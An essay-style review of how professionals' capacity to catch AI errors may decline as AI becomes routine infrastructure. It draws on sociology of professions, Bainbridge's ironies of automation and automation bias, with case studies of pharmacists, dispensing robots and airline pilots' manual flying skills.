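# Infrastructural AI and professionals' capacity to oversee it

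## Professions, infrastructure and what it takes to check a machine

Doctors, lawyers, accountants and programmers now do much of their work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read scans, sort documents, flag transactions or write code. These systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a qualified professional who checks the output and corrects them. Hospitals and firms rely on this safeguard, and some lawmakers have made human oversight a legal duty. How well it works depends on the professional's *oversight capacity*, the ability to notice a system's error, recognise it as one and act on it. This requires attention, competence, information, time and authority, and a professional who has most of these can easily lack one.

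Professionals' capacity to oversee an AI system may shrink as the system improves. People keep an eye on a new tool that often goes wrong, but after a few years of good results they stop thinking about it. It has then become *infrastructural AI*, meaning AI so built into routine work that people rely on it without noticing it until it fails. By then the professionals may have gone years without doing the task themselves, and their younger colleagues may never have done it at all. In radiology, *Reconfiguring work* reports that regulators have cleared or approved over a thousand AI tools. Factories and cockpits went through similar automation before AI, and sociologists and psychologists have argued for half a century about what it does to skilled people.

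### Who owns a task

In *The System of Professions* (1988), which gave the study of professions much of its present vocabulary, the American sociologist Andrew Abbott divided professional work into three parts. *Diagnosis* turns a client's trouble into a case of something the profession knows about. *Treatment* is the action the professional takes or recommends. *Inference* is the reasoning that connects the two when the connection is not obvious. A doctor needs far more inference when a patient's symptoms fit two diseases with opposite treatments than when writing the usual prescription for a common rash. Professionals seldom do this work from memory alone. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice*, a sociological study that applies Abbott's scheme, lists classifications, databases and expert systems among their ordinary tools, so part of their knowledge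 was stored in artefacts well before the present generation of AI.

Abbott calls the link between a profession and its work *jurisdiction*, a recognised claim to define a kind of work, to perform it and to judge whether someone has done it well. Professions win jurisdiction by persuading the public, legal authorities and the people they work beside that their knowledge equips them to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it". *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, takes this phrase of Abbott's as its starting point. A profession rarely wins everything it claims. It may control a task outright, supervise another profession that performs it, or divide the field with a rival by function or by type of client. These settlements change over time. Doctors traditionally held the right to prescribe medicines, but *Nurse prescribing of medicines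 in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* describes how a growing number of countries extended it to nurses, on terms that differ widely between countries.

Jurisdictions also fall vacant. A new technology, law or kind of organisation can weaken the group that holds a task or strengthen a neighbouring group, which then takes the task over. The neighbouring group may give up another task to do so, leaving that one open to a third group. *Task reallocation* is the general name for moving a task from one group to another group, an organisation or a machine. Machines complicate it because tasks have both objective and subjective qualities, a distinction that *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix* takes from Abbott. The objective qualities come from technology or organisation, and the subjective ones from a culture's habit of assigning the task to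 a certain group. People fight mostly over the subjective ones. Software that reads a scan can quickly change the objective task, but people still have to decide who is responsible for the reading.

Abstract knowledge protects a profession in these contests. Abbott observes that beauticians can obtain a licence and estate agents can write a code of ethics, but "only a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks" (quoted by the philosopher Daniel Little in *The professions as an object of study*, 2008). Medicine took over alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children by redefining them as medical conditions. *A Disputed Hegemony*, a history of Dutch neurosurgery between 1930 and 1952, uses the same idea to trace how the young specialty marked off its territory.

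Abstraction protects a profession's claim to its work but does not ensure that its members can still do that work. *Do Professions Remain Analytically Distinct From Non‐Professional Occupations* argues that professions stay distinct, however much their daily tasks change, because they control who may enter and who may use the title. If that is right, a profession could keep its licence, its title and its legal duty to check a machine long after its members had lost the practised skill that made the check useful. A theory about competition between groups gives little reason to look for such a loss, because it can happen without a rival taking any of the work.

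### Three expectations about one law firm

Sociologists have at least three ideas about what happens when a law firm buys software to review contracts that its trainees used to review by hand.

Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers use machines to separate the planning of work from its execution. Once the planning is done in an office or built into the machine, the employer can hire cheaper workers for what remains and control them more closely. Braverman called this the degradation of work, and later writers call it deskilling. On this view, the firm will replace its trainees with lower-paid staff who click through the software's results, and it buys the software partly to bring about this loss of skill.

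Abbott's theory points to a contest instead. The lawyers will give up the part of the job they value least, keep the part that justifies their fees, and redescribe legal work so that the new division looks natural. Software engineers, or accountants with their own software, may take over some of the work.

The third expectation comes from scholars who doubt that expertise is something a machine could take. The sociologist Gil Eyal distinguishes experts, who hold jurisdiction, from expertise, a network of people, devices, concepts and institutions that together get a task done. Pakarinen and Huising apply this idea to AI in their 2023 article *Relational Expertise*, which they summarise in emlyon's *What AI Can't Know*. They criticise forecasts made by listing a profession's skills and counting how many a machine can match. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, which adopts their distinction,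 calls the assumption behind such forecasts "substantialist" because it treats expertise as a bounded, codifiable substance that can be removed from its setting. Pakarinen and Huising argue that professionals generate expertise among particular colleagues and technologies, apply it with particular clients, and need other people to recognise it before it has any effect. A good lawyer, for example, knows how to navigate a court as well as what the law is. On this view, a law firm's software will miss much of what its lawyers know, someone will have to translate the output for clients, and clients will still hold a lawyer responsible.

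The experience of firms in England looks most like Abbott's contest. *How Professional Actions Connect and Protect* (Faulconbridge, Henriksen and Seabrooke, 2021) reports few signs of AI displacing accountants or lawyers. The professionals let software take over document review and the selection of audit samples with little resistance. They kept the work of interpreting the results and deciding what to do about them, which Abbott calls inference and treatment. Trainees began teaching the software, setting the parameters of an analysis to suit the risk, and collating the output for their seniors. A new group of technologists also joined, and in some firms technologists became partners.

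This differs from Braverman's account, since the professionals redrew the line themselves and few jobs were lost. But his question about who loses the practice still applies. The partners reserved inference for professionals, but trainees no longer did the reading from which earlier trainees had presumably learned to infer. The risk that people fail to acquire a skill because a machine does the work from which they used to learn it is called *never-skilling*. The English research covers tasks and boundaries but doesn't show what the trainees could do five years later. Generative systems have since put the line under pressure too. The software in those firms mainly extracted information from documents, whereas generative systems write new text. Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues point out in *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* that this brings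 the systems into interpretation and advice, the work the partners had reserved for professionals.

The relational argument is right that clients hold professionals responsible, but this reassuring point is also its weakest, because a person can be responsible for a system's advice without being able to judge it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure while having little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. *Accountability diffusion* occurs when responsibility is spread over developer, buyer and user until nobody clearly answers for an error. In both cases, the presence of a professional is poor evidence that anyone was in a position to catch the mistake.

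### One scanner, two hospitals

If managers and professions both have choices to make, the same machine should be able to shift expertise to different people in different workplaces. *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring*, a 1986 study by the American organisational researcher Stephen Barley, followed two Massachusetts hospitals, given the names Suburban and Urban, as they began to use identical computed tomography (CT) scanners, which build cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Barley observed the radiologists, who interpret the images, and the technologists, who run the machines, before the scanners came into use and for nearly nine months afterwards.

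*A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells the story. Suburban started with one radiologist and two technologists who knew CT, and two technologists who did not. For three weeks the radiologist and the technologists moved towards solving problems together. In the fourth week five radiologists with no CT experience began to rotate through the unit, and relations worsened. Technologists discreetly taught the radiologists. Radiologists asked technologists about pathology, which was supposed to be the radiologists' subject, and blamed them for equipment faults. Eventually the radiologists withdrew to their office and the technologists made the routine scanning decisions.

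At Urban, the expertise was reversed. The two radiologists knew CT, while the eight technologists had experience in other kinds of imaging. The radiologists gave orders without reasons, contradicted their own orders and took over the controls. The technologists could see no pattern to learn from and kept asking what to do next, so the radiologists concluded that the technologists were not trying to learn. When the radiologists stayed away for about two weeks to encourage independence, the technologists followed them to their office with questions. The mood changed only after the hospital transferred the four technologists the radiologists thought least competent and brought in radiologists new to CT. Each group then began to ask the other for help, though the radiologists stayed close and kept more of their traditional authority than those at Suburban.

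Barley concluded from this that the scanner had been an occasion for reorganisation, and that the distribution of expertise helped to explain the form the reorganisation took. Black and colleagues simulated this idea and found that the benefits of a new machine tend to arrive soonest when neither occupation knows much more than the other about operating it.

The statistical half of Barley's study is less secure. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome*, re-analysed the data with a transformed outcome variable, a power curve instead of a straight line, and fewer variables marking separate phases. On those assumptions, the two departments did not decentralise at different rates or over a different number of phases. That removes a good deal of the contrast between the hospitals, but it leaves a comparison within Suburban that needs no regression. The scanner there stayed the same,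 but after the doctors changed, the same people no longer held both knowledge of the machine and authority over its use. Two departments are a small sample, but they are enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a machine by itself determines who holds the expertise. Suburban is also a troubling case for oversight, because the radiologists produced the diagnoses and outranked the technologists but knew less about the scanner than the technologists did.

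### When a tool drops out of sight

Everyone in Barley's hospitals was arguing about the scanner. A system is harder to oversee once people no longer argue about it. The classic account of how a technology reaches that point, *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996), is based on a system that never reached it. Star and Ruhleder interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists at 25 laboratories, the intended users of the Worm Community System, a shared digital library for geneticists who study a tiny nematode. Most of those they asked liked the system, but most had not signed on to it, and many used the early World Wide Web for the same purpose.

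Star and Ruhleder concluded that one should ask *when* something is infrastructure, and for whom, before asking what it is. A household's water supply is infrastructure to a cook making dinner, but to a plumber it is the thing to be worked on. They list eight properties of infrastructure. It sits inside other structures and technologies. It supports a task without anyone having to set it up afresh, and it reaches beyond a single event or site. People learn it as part of joining a group, so newcomers still see what members take for granted. It shapes the group's working conventions and is shaped by them. It connects to other tools through standards. It grows on an installed base and inherits its limits, as when optical fibres run along old railway lines. Finally, it becomes visible when it breaks, as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out.

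Most of these properties describe AI quite well once a hospital or law office has used it for a few years. A radiologist who trained with the software already running learned it as members of a profession do, as part of learning to read scans. The engineer who maintains the software still sees it as a separate object that might be wrong, but cannot read scans.

Visibility on breakdown is the property of infrastructure that matters most for oversight, and AI does not reliably have it. Everyone in a building notices a power cut, but a wrong answer from an AI system arrives in the same format and at the same speed as a right one, without interrupting any work, so the failure stays invisible. Examining the output more closely does not always help. As Faulconbridge and colleagues note in their paper on generative systems, an accountant whose software picks out suspicious transactions can see which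 ones it selected, but not why it selected them or which others it nearly selected.

*Automation bias* makes this worse. It is people's tendency to accept a system's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term in the 1990s, distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. A doctor makes an error of commission by abandoning a correct diagnosis because the software disagrees, and an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software marked nothing. Telling doctors to check every alert carefully would not prevent the error of omission, because the software gave no alert to check.

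### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people who oversee automatic systems would struggle, long before the problem concerned radiologists or lawyers. She wrote about operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who thinks operators are slow and unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and they must also monitor the rest. People the designer did not trust with easy cases therefore have to handle the hard ones, without the easy ones to prepare them.

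Operators who mostly monitor an automated process are also out of practice when they have to take over. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. The fine timing this requires fades with disuse, so an expert who has spent long enough monitoring may turn back into something like a beginner, and will discover this when the plant is malfunctioning and needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people easily retrieve what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what follows. Operators also maintain a mental picture of the plant's current state, which someone just summoned by an alarm lacks. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to build up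 this picture.

Bainbridge saw that the damage might take a generation to appear. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 were former manual operators, and there was concern that the plants depended on skills their successors would not have. When a former operator loses a skill through lack of practice, that is *skill erosion*. Never-skilling describes a recruit who never ran the plant by hand, and who therefore has no earlier, higher level of skill to compare with.

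Monitoring a machine is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments going back to 1950 as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer got the job because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator also cannot verify its decisions one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable. This means relying on the same human judgement that the computer was installed to replace because it was not good enough.

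Bainbridge did not oppose automation. The same paper reports simulator work in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit, where the task was more complex. Bainbridge recommends a short period of hands-on control in each shift, simulator practice where that is impossible, alarms for rare events, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of gracefully. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so training for those faults has to teach general strategies. The last irony in the paper is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

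Professional work differs in time pressure and feedback from work in the control rooms and cockpits covered by the research Bainbridge reviewed. An operator there may have seconds to act, while a lawyer usually has days. This favours the lawyer, since Bainbridge thought people impressive problem-solvers when time is not pressing. But professionals may wait much longer to learn of their mistakes. An operator who makes a wrong move in a plant often sees the dials respond, while a lawyer's bad contract clause or a doctor's missed tumour may produce no signal for years. If people build and keep skill through feedback, this delay is a serious handicap, and having more time for each task does not remove it.

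### The argument, step by step

From these materials one can build an argument that starts with good technology and ends with weak oversight:

1. Professionals come to rely on AI as infrastructure: they use it as a matter of routine and stop noticing it.
2. They therefore practise the underlying task less.
3. With less practice their skill declines, through erosion in those who had it and never-skilling in those who come later.
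4. Catching the system's errors still takes that skill.
5. Nobody notices the loss, or nobody pays to prevent it.

If all five premises hold, professionals still have a duty to oversee AI but lose the capacity to do so. Any of the five can be false in a given profession.

People do not always come to rely on a new system. The Worm Community System's users were well disposed to it, but it never became a routine part of their work. Professionals also do not always get less practice, since a machine that takes the simple cases may leave them with more of the difficult ones, which could be better practice. The most direct test of skill is *unassisted performance*, meaning how well a professional does the task without the system. Surveys of how confident or worried people feel are a poor substitute.

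Optimists and pessimists probably differ most over whether checking still needs the old skill. Checking is sometimes much easier than doing. Even people who could never have prepared a balance sheet can see that it doesn't balance. Another machine may also do some of the checking, as Bainbridge's alarms would, though she asked who notices when the alarm system fails. But in much professional work, checking means doing the task again. To confirm that a scan shows no tumour, someone has to read the scan. In such work, people still need the old skill to oversee the machine, even though they no longer need it to produce the work.

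Whether anyone notices the loss of expertise and pays to prevent it depends on institutions. Each hospital or firm saves money by letting the machine do the work, but the expertise they share can decline without appearing in anyone's accounts. Regulators, professional bodies and employers could all pay to maintain it. A profession that saw the problem in time would most likely stop the process at this step, because the earlier steps are mostly by-products of using a tool that works.

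### Why falling errors can hide falling oversight

A simple product makes oversight capacity easier to reason about:

P(error caught) = P(looks) × P(recognises it) × P(can act)

The first factor is the chance that the professional examines the faulty output, the second is the chance that they then recognise the error, and the third is the chance that they can then get it corrected. Attention and time mainly affect the first factor, competence and information the second, and authority and time the third. Because the factors are multiplied, their product can never exceed the smallest of them. If a hospital gives its doctors an unrestricted right to overrule the software, it raises P(can act), but this doesn't help when the doctors no longer examine the output.

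The factors also depend on the machine. People look less at a system that is nearly always right, so P(looks) will tend to fall as the system gets better. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the consequences.

A clinic handles 1,000 cases a year with a system that errs in 10% of them. The doctors examine every output, recognise four in five errors and are free to correct what they find, so they catch 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 80%. Of the 100 errors, 20 get through, which is 2% of cases. The vendor then cuts the system's error rate to 2%. Over the years, the doctors come to examine only two in five outputs and recognise half of the errors in those, so they catch 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 20%. Of the 20 errors, 16 get through, which is 1.6% of cases, so the clinic's results both look better and are better than before.

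Now conditions change, perhaps because the clinic buys a different scanner or starts to see a different sort of patient, and the system again errs in 10% of cases. The doctors still catch 20% of the errors, so 80 get through, or 8% of cases. That is four times as many as when the system had the same error rate but the doctors were good at catching its errors.

The arithmetic partly supports both sides. With a catch rate of 20%, the clinic no longer does better than it did in the early years once the system's error rate passes 2.5%, a small increase from 2%. Yet if bad conditions affect fewer than one case in sixteen over the long run, the clinic still lets through fewer errors on average than it did at the start, and a manager could reasonably accept that trade. Whether the trade is acceptable depends largely on whether the bad cases are spread over years or all fall in the same month.

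Comparing the clinic with its own past also makes it look better than it should. If doctors had kept their old catch rate while using the better system, they would have let through errors in 0.4% of cases instead of 1.6%. A chart of results before and after the improvement would not reveal these 12 extra errors per 1,000 cases, because the overall error rate still fell.

Someone has to measure the catch rate, either by testing the doctors without the system or by planting known errors among its outputs. Bainbridge warned against artificial failures, arguing that operators who encounter them stop trusting the system. Testing doctors without the system avoids that problem but takes them away from their patients, and whoever proposes it will have to justify to the clinic's managers spending money on a safeguard when the error figures look better than ever.

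## Pharmacists after factories took over making medicines

In 1900 most prescriptions in the United States were still recipes. The pharmacist measured and mixed the ingredients and made them into a liquid, pill or suppository, work known as *compounding*. By 1970 factories made almost every medicine, and pharmacists usually counted finished tablets into bottles. No AI was involved, but pharmacists lost their central skill long enough ago for historians to trace what the profession did next and who took over checking the medicines.

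### How pharmacists stopped making medicines

After the American Civil War, manufacturers began to sell the basic ingredients of medicines, which pharmacists had previously prepared in their own shops. The University of Wisconsin School of Pharmacy (2016) says this let people with less training enter the trade, and that pharmacy's leaders feared these "mere shopkeepers" would lower its standing. Manufacturers later took over finished medicines as well. In *Pharmacy in the American Century* (American Institute of the History of Pharmacy, 2000), the historian Gregory Higby dates the start of compounding's decline to the turn of the twentieth century, when companies introduced synthetic drugs such as aspirin. These were easy to press into tablets, and they displaced the older liquid mixtures of plant extracts.

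*Towards a Greater Professional Standing* (Urick and Meggs, 2019) reports that about 75% of prescriptions still needed some compounding in the 1920s and 1930s. The share fell to 25% by 1950, less than 5% by 1960 and 1% by 1970. Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacy Compounding Is Flourishing Once Again* (2005) puts the earlier share lower, at about 60% in the 1930s and 1940s. On either estimate, a pharmacist who qualified in the 1930s could have seen compounding go from routine to rare before retiring.

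Pharmacy schools were slow to react. In 1928 they agreed to require a four-year degree, and students spent much of it learning to compound medicines, a skill graduates had less and less use for as factories took over the work.

Pharmacists might have used their knowledge to advise patients instead, but their own code of ethics forbade it. The American Pharmaceutical Association's 1952 code told pharmacists not to discuss "the therapeutic effects or composition of a prescription" with a patient, and a 1922 version had said much the same. Labels commonly left out the name of the drug. A federal law that took effect in 1952 limited refills, and most states banned pharmacists from substituting one product for another. Pharmacists called their remaining work "lick, stick and pour". But business was good. Pharmacies had long made most of their money from soda fountains, cosmetics and cigars, and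 in the 1950s the number of prescriptions rose dramatically.

### An incomplete profession

Several sociologists concluded that pharmacy was not quite a profession. The best-known version of this argument is Denzin and Mettlin's *Incomplete professionalization* (1968), which held that pharmacists advertised, sold goods unrelated to medicine for profit and put personal goals ahead of professional ones. It also held that they lacked a distinct body of knowledge and a single organisation to control their members. The label upset some pharmacists. A pharmacist's lecture, the Harvey Whitney Award's *1976 Award Recipient*, lists "marginal", "limited" and "peripheral" among the other adjectives social scientists had applied to the profession.

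Robert Dingwall and Elizabeth Wilson replied in 1995 that medicine and law would fail many of the same tests. That seems right, and Abbott also rejected such checklists and asked instead what work a profession controls. But pharmacists in the 1960s did badly by that standard too. They controlled the handing over of medicines, while manufacturers made the medicines and doctors decided who should take them.

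Birenbaum's *Reprofessionalization in pharmacy* (1982) examines how pharmacists were responding to threats to their traditional role from technology, finance and a new division of labour. They were trying to "reprofessionalize" by founding organisations, raising training standards and taking on clinical responsibility. Clinical responsibility was the most ambitious of these, because it meant claiming a say in how patients used drugs.

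### From the drug to the patient

Individual pharmacists made some of the first attempts to find a new role. Eugene White, a pharmacist in Virginia, was tired of selling lawn seed and cutting window glass between prescriptions. In 1960 he removed the soda fountain and the toys from his shop, built a semi-private area for talking to patients and kept a record of each family's prescriptions. A pharmacist can use such a record to spot dangerous combinations of drugs prescribed by different doctors. Later in the decade, the Ninth Floor Project at the University of California, San Francisco put pharmacists in a small pharmacy close to a hospital's patients. They prepared individual doses, took over the mixing of some drugs from nurses and answered clinical questions.

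These experiments gave pharmacists a new role to claim. In 1965 the pharmacist Donald Brodie described the profession's main function as "drug-use control". In 1969 the association rewrote its code, dropping the ban on sharing information and telling pharmacists to put the patient's health and safety first.

Pharmacies installed computers in the 1970s to bill insurers, then found that they could search the same records for dangerous drug interactions, according to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy. The pharmacist's new checking role therefore relied on computers almost from the start. Counselling patients remained an ambition until 1990, when the federal government required it for prescriptions under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

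Longer degrees were the most contested part of the programme. A national survey of the profession, begun in 1946, had recommended a six-year Doctor of Pharmacy degree. Most deans of pharmacy schools preferred no change, and chain stores wanted to keep the four-year degree, mainly because it held down wages. The two sides settled on a five-year degree, starting in 1960. A proposal to make the doctorate universal narrowly failed in a 1985 vote of the colleges' association. Four years later, the accrediting body announced that it intended to require the doctorate anyway. The chains' trade association still opposed this well into the 1990s, and the changeover finished in 2005.

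Pharmacists' training changed much more than their work. A 2009 survey cited by Urick and Meggs found that community pharmacists, who work in shops rather than hospitals, spent 70–78% of their time dispensing and only 8–11% on patient care. A later survey found that they spent about an hour a day on patient care. One large network processed 2.4 million claims for reviews of patients' medicines in 2016, an average of less than one a week for each of the 50,000 participating pharmacists. Pharmacists had more success with vaccination. By 2010 every state let them give at least some vaccines, and in the 2014–15 season more than a fifth of the people vaccinated against flu got the injection in a pharmacy or shop.

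Hospital pharmacists have moved further from dispensing than community pharmacists have. For *Changing status in health care*, Altman, Mandy and Gard interviewed 20 pharmacists in the south of England. Those in hospitals and other public health services were handing the dispensary over to technicians and building up clinical expertise, while those in community pharmacies were still mostly dispensing. One interviewee called the two "almost distinct professions". The sample is small, but there is a plausible financial reason for the difference. Community pharmacies earn most of their income from dispensing fees, so owners lose income when pharmacists spend time giving advice instead. Owners can also resist the change directly. *Social Pharmacy and Clinical Pharmacy* reports that after ownership reforms in three Nordic countries, new commercial owners easily blocked attempts to make community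 pharmacies more professional.

### Who checks the drug now

This clinical work does not include checking that a tablet's contents match its label. A pharmacist who compounded a medicine was responsible for its quality, and had to choose sound ingredients, measure them correctly and keep everything clean. Most pharmacists no longer do this, and many could not. Pharmacy schools still teach some basic compounding, but according to the National Academies' *An Overview of Compounding* (2020), relatively few pharmacists have specialised training in it. About 7,500 of some 56,000 community pharmacies in the United States specialise in compounding.

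Manufacturers and regulators took over the checking of medicines. Manufacturers test their products in their own laboratories, against standards that come partly from pharmacopoeias, the official books of requirements for medicines. According to GoodRx, the American one, the *United States Pharmacopeia*, began in 1820 with a group of physicians who were worried about poor-quality medicines. Women's International Pharmacy's *The Evolution of Compounding* records that a 1906 federal act barred mislabelled and contaminated products from interstate commerce, and that a broader act replaced it in 1938. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now approves both new drugs and the processes for making them.

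This is probably better oversight than the old pharmacist could offer. Small differences in mixing order, temperature or time can change how a medicine performs. According to the National Academies, the manufacturing protocols that the FDA approves reliably give a safe and effective product, while nobody standardises or tests compounding procedures in that way. Formulation scientists do the difficult work of designing a stable medicine, and compounding pharmacists often lack their training and data.

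A profession can lose a skill while society keeps the oversight that the skill once provided. Pharmacists don't have to be able to check factory-made tablets, because somebody else checks them first. People who worry about AI usually assume that whoever uses a system's output has to be able to check it.

Tablets are unusually easy to check at a distance, though. Each batch is meant to be identical, so a laboratory can test a few tablets against a written standard to judge the rest. A contract or a scan concerns one client or patient, and software that passes a test on a thousand other scans may still misread this one. Central testing can establish how often AI errs, but someone may still have to find the individual errors.

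### The New England Compounding Center

The arrangement also works only for producers that someone inspects. The New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy, made drugs on a scale closer to a factory's. In the summer and autumn of 2012 it shipped over 17,000 vials of an injectable steroid from three contaminated lots, according to a statement in Vote Smart's *Hearing of the Health Subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2013). Patients who received the injections developed fungal meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. By April 2013 the outbreak had killed 53 people and made more than 700 ill, as reported in Fox News' *FDA had many complaints on Massachusetts pharmacy, report says*, and the death toll later rose.

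Inspectors who went in after the outbreak found mould inside the hoods where staff prepared drugs, and white filaments in the machines meant to sterilise them, according to RAPS's *Hamburg to be Hauled Before House Committee Again*. The FDA had sent the company a warning letter in 2006 and then received numerous complaints from health professionals, patients and others. A report by the Republican staff of a House committee, described by American Medical News (2013), found that the FDA considered inspections over the next six years but "repeatedly delayed and ultimately canceled" them. In 2011 the agency suspended inspections of compounding pharmacies because its lawyers doubted it had the authority to police them.

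State pharmacy boards had traditionally overseen compounders, but they were no substitute. When Democratic staff surveyed the states, only five boards could estimate how many inspections they had made (Nature World News, 2013). Compounders, unlike manufacturers, did not have to register with the FDA. Democrats concluded that the agency needed more power, while Republicans argued that it could have used its existing powers to shut the company down. Both agreed that someone should have stopped the company, but they disagreed about who was responsible for doing so, which is an example of accountability diffusion.

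The FDA had enough information to investigate further but stopped because it was unsure of its authority, so it would be a mistake to blame the deaths on ordinary pharmacists forgetting how to compound. Still, the loss of the skill may have made such an accident larger, because a specialised supplier can send a contaminated medicine to clinics across a country, while a pharmacist who contaminates one prescription endangers one patient. People interviewed for *Magistral Compounding with 3D Printing* said that pharmacies had given up compounding because of its cost, the space it took and the difficulty of maintaining quality, and because they could get supplies from specialised facilities instead.

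Congress responded in 2013 with the Compounding Quality Act, Title I of the Drug Quality and Security Act (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Majority Memorandum for January 30, 2018 Subcommittee on Health Hearing*, 2018). The law created a category of "outsourcing facilities", which may make drugs in bulk and ship them across state lines without a prescription for each patient if they meet federal requirements. They must also report their output to the FDA every six months.

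This closed only part of the gap. Registration is voluntary, and the National Academies counted only about 70 registered facilities and thought others were probably operating unlawfully outside the system. Some ordinary compounding pharmacies had become large corporations that supplied thousands of patients in several states, yet they did not have to report how much medicine they made. The organisation behind the *United States Pharmacopeia* sets standards for these pharmacies but cannot enforce them. States can, but their enforcement varies a good deal. The number of patients receiving compounded drugs under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, rose from 73,368 in 2006 to 279,873 in 2015.

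### Robots in the dispensary

Pharmacists who wanted to spend their days with patients needed to hand off dispensing, and some hospitals bought robots for this. In *Reconfiguring Boundary Relations*, Barrett and colleagues (2011) studied two hospital pharmacies in the United Kingdom that installed robots in 2004 and 2005. Each robot held about 10,000 items and used barcodes to store and fetch them. The researchers observed for 20 days and conducted 41 interviews with pharmacists, technicians, assistants and others.

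Pharmacists gained the extra time they had hoped for to do research and see patients on the wards. They still screened prescriptions, which only they were allowed to do. Technicians had spent much of their time picking boxes off shelves, which staff called "shopping". Now they learned to clear jams, maintain the robot and change its software, and the senior ones became hard to replace. Neither group felt deskilled, and the pharmacists welcomed the technicians' new expertise because it freed them to work elsewhere.

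Much of this made work harder for the assistants, who stocked the shelves and supplied the wards. They had to feed boxes into the robot one at a time, and its software gave loading a lower priority than patients' prescriptions and ward orders. They had no password, so they couldn't fix even a simple jam. One day an assistant had to fetch a technician at least five times, once for a repair that took about five seconds. Pharmacists and technicians had planned the installation without the assistants and decided who got access; the machinery itself didn't require this arrangement.

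The two sites turned out much alike, unlike the hospitals in Barley's study of scanners. Barrett and colleagues attribute this largely to software, since a fix devised in one pharmacy could easily be copied in the other. The pharmacies also shared a chief pharmacist, who had argued for buying the robots.

Dispensing became faster and overall error rates fell, but after the first pharmacy fitted a longer loading belt, the robot sometimes delivered a medicine that nobody had asked for. Staff didn't need the old craft to catch these errors, because a pharmacist or an accredited technician still checked each patient's order before it went out and could see the wrong name on the box. The cause was harder to find. It appeared to be digital, but pharmacists and technicians reasoned that the "robot can't get it wrong" and began standing over the assistants to watch them load. A pharmacy manager who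 did this realized that features built into the system made accurate loading difficult. The assistants had come close to being a moral crumple zone, because they were suspected of causing the errors of a machine they were not allowed to adjust. The robot was still making these errors when the researchers finished their fieldwork.

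## Airline pilots and the automated cockpit

When the automation disconnects in mid-flight, the pilots have to take over its work at once, however long ago they last did it. They cannot rely on someone else having done the work beforehand, as pharmacists can when a laboratory has already tested a batch of tablets. Pilots are tested regularly, however, so researchers and investigators can compare what they did in training with what they did in an emergency.

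### What the computers took over

A pilot flying by hand on instruments continually scans the dials, works out which control movements will hold the right course, height and speed, and makes them. In a modern airliner, a *flight director* calculates these movements and shows them as crossbars on a display, and an autopilot and autothrottle can carry them out. Pilots enter the route before departure as a series of points, and the *flight management computer* tracks the aircraft's position, detects when it reaches each point and directs it to the next. Another system monitors the instruments, identifies failures and often suggests a remedy.

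Pilots still have to supervise the automation. When the computer calculates where to start the descent, they are supposed to do a rough calculation of their own, and when it takes up a new course, they should check the chart. Bainbridge doubted that people could monitor a reliable machine for long. But if pilots do follow the computer's work, doing so might also keep them in practice.

### Sixteen pilots without their computers

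Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this on 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each spent about five hours in a NASA simulator, flying into an airport most of them didn't know. A second pilot, working for the researchers, did what the participant asked but offered no advice.

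The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. During the arrival, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with the autopilot on, and 15% with the autopilot and flight director off, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all these aids off.

Navigation was much worse. Without the computer and its map, the pilots had to steer by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. All but one could still tune the beacon, but many then lost track of the flight. Four read out a descent from the chart but did not carry it out. Seven misjudged by two nautical miles or more the point at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must abandon the approach. Three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Casner told Inside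 Science that it is "flat-out intellectual work" to keep a picture of the aircraft's position in one's head.

The researchers also disabled the failure warnings and introduced three instrument faults. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but were less good at identifying the fault. Twelve followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned height, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When every airspeed reading was false, all but one set off the warning for a *stall*, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Half the pilots solved the problem within two warnings, while the rest had between four and 13.

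About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills only if they follow what the automation does rather than just letting it run. This is tentative because the study had only 16 volunteers, and pilots who navigate badly may simply find the computer's work harder to follow.

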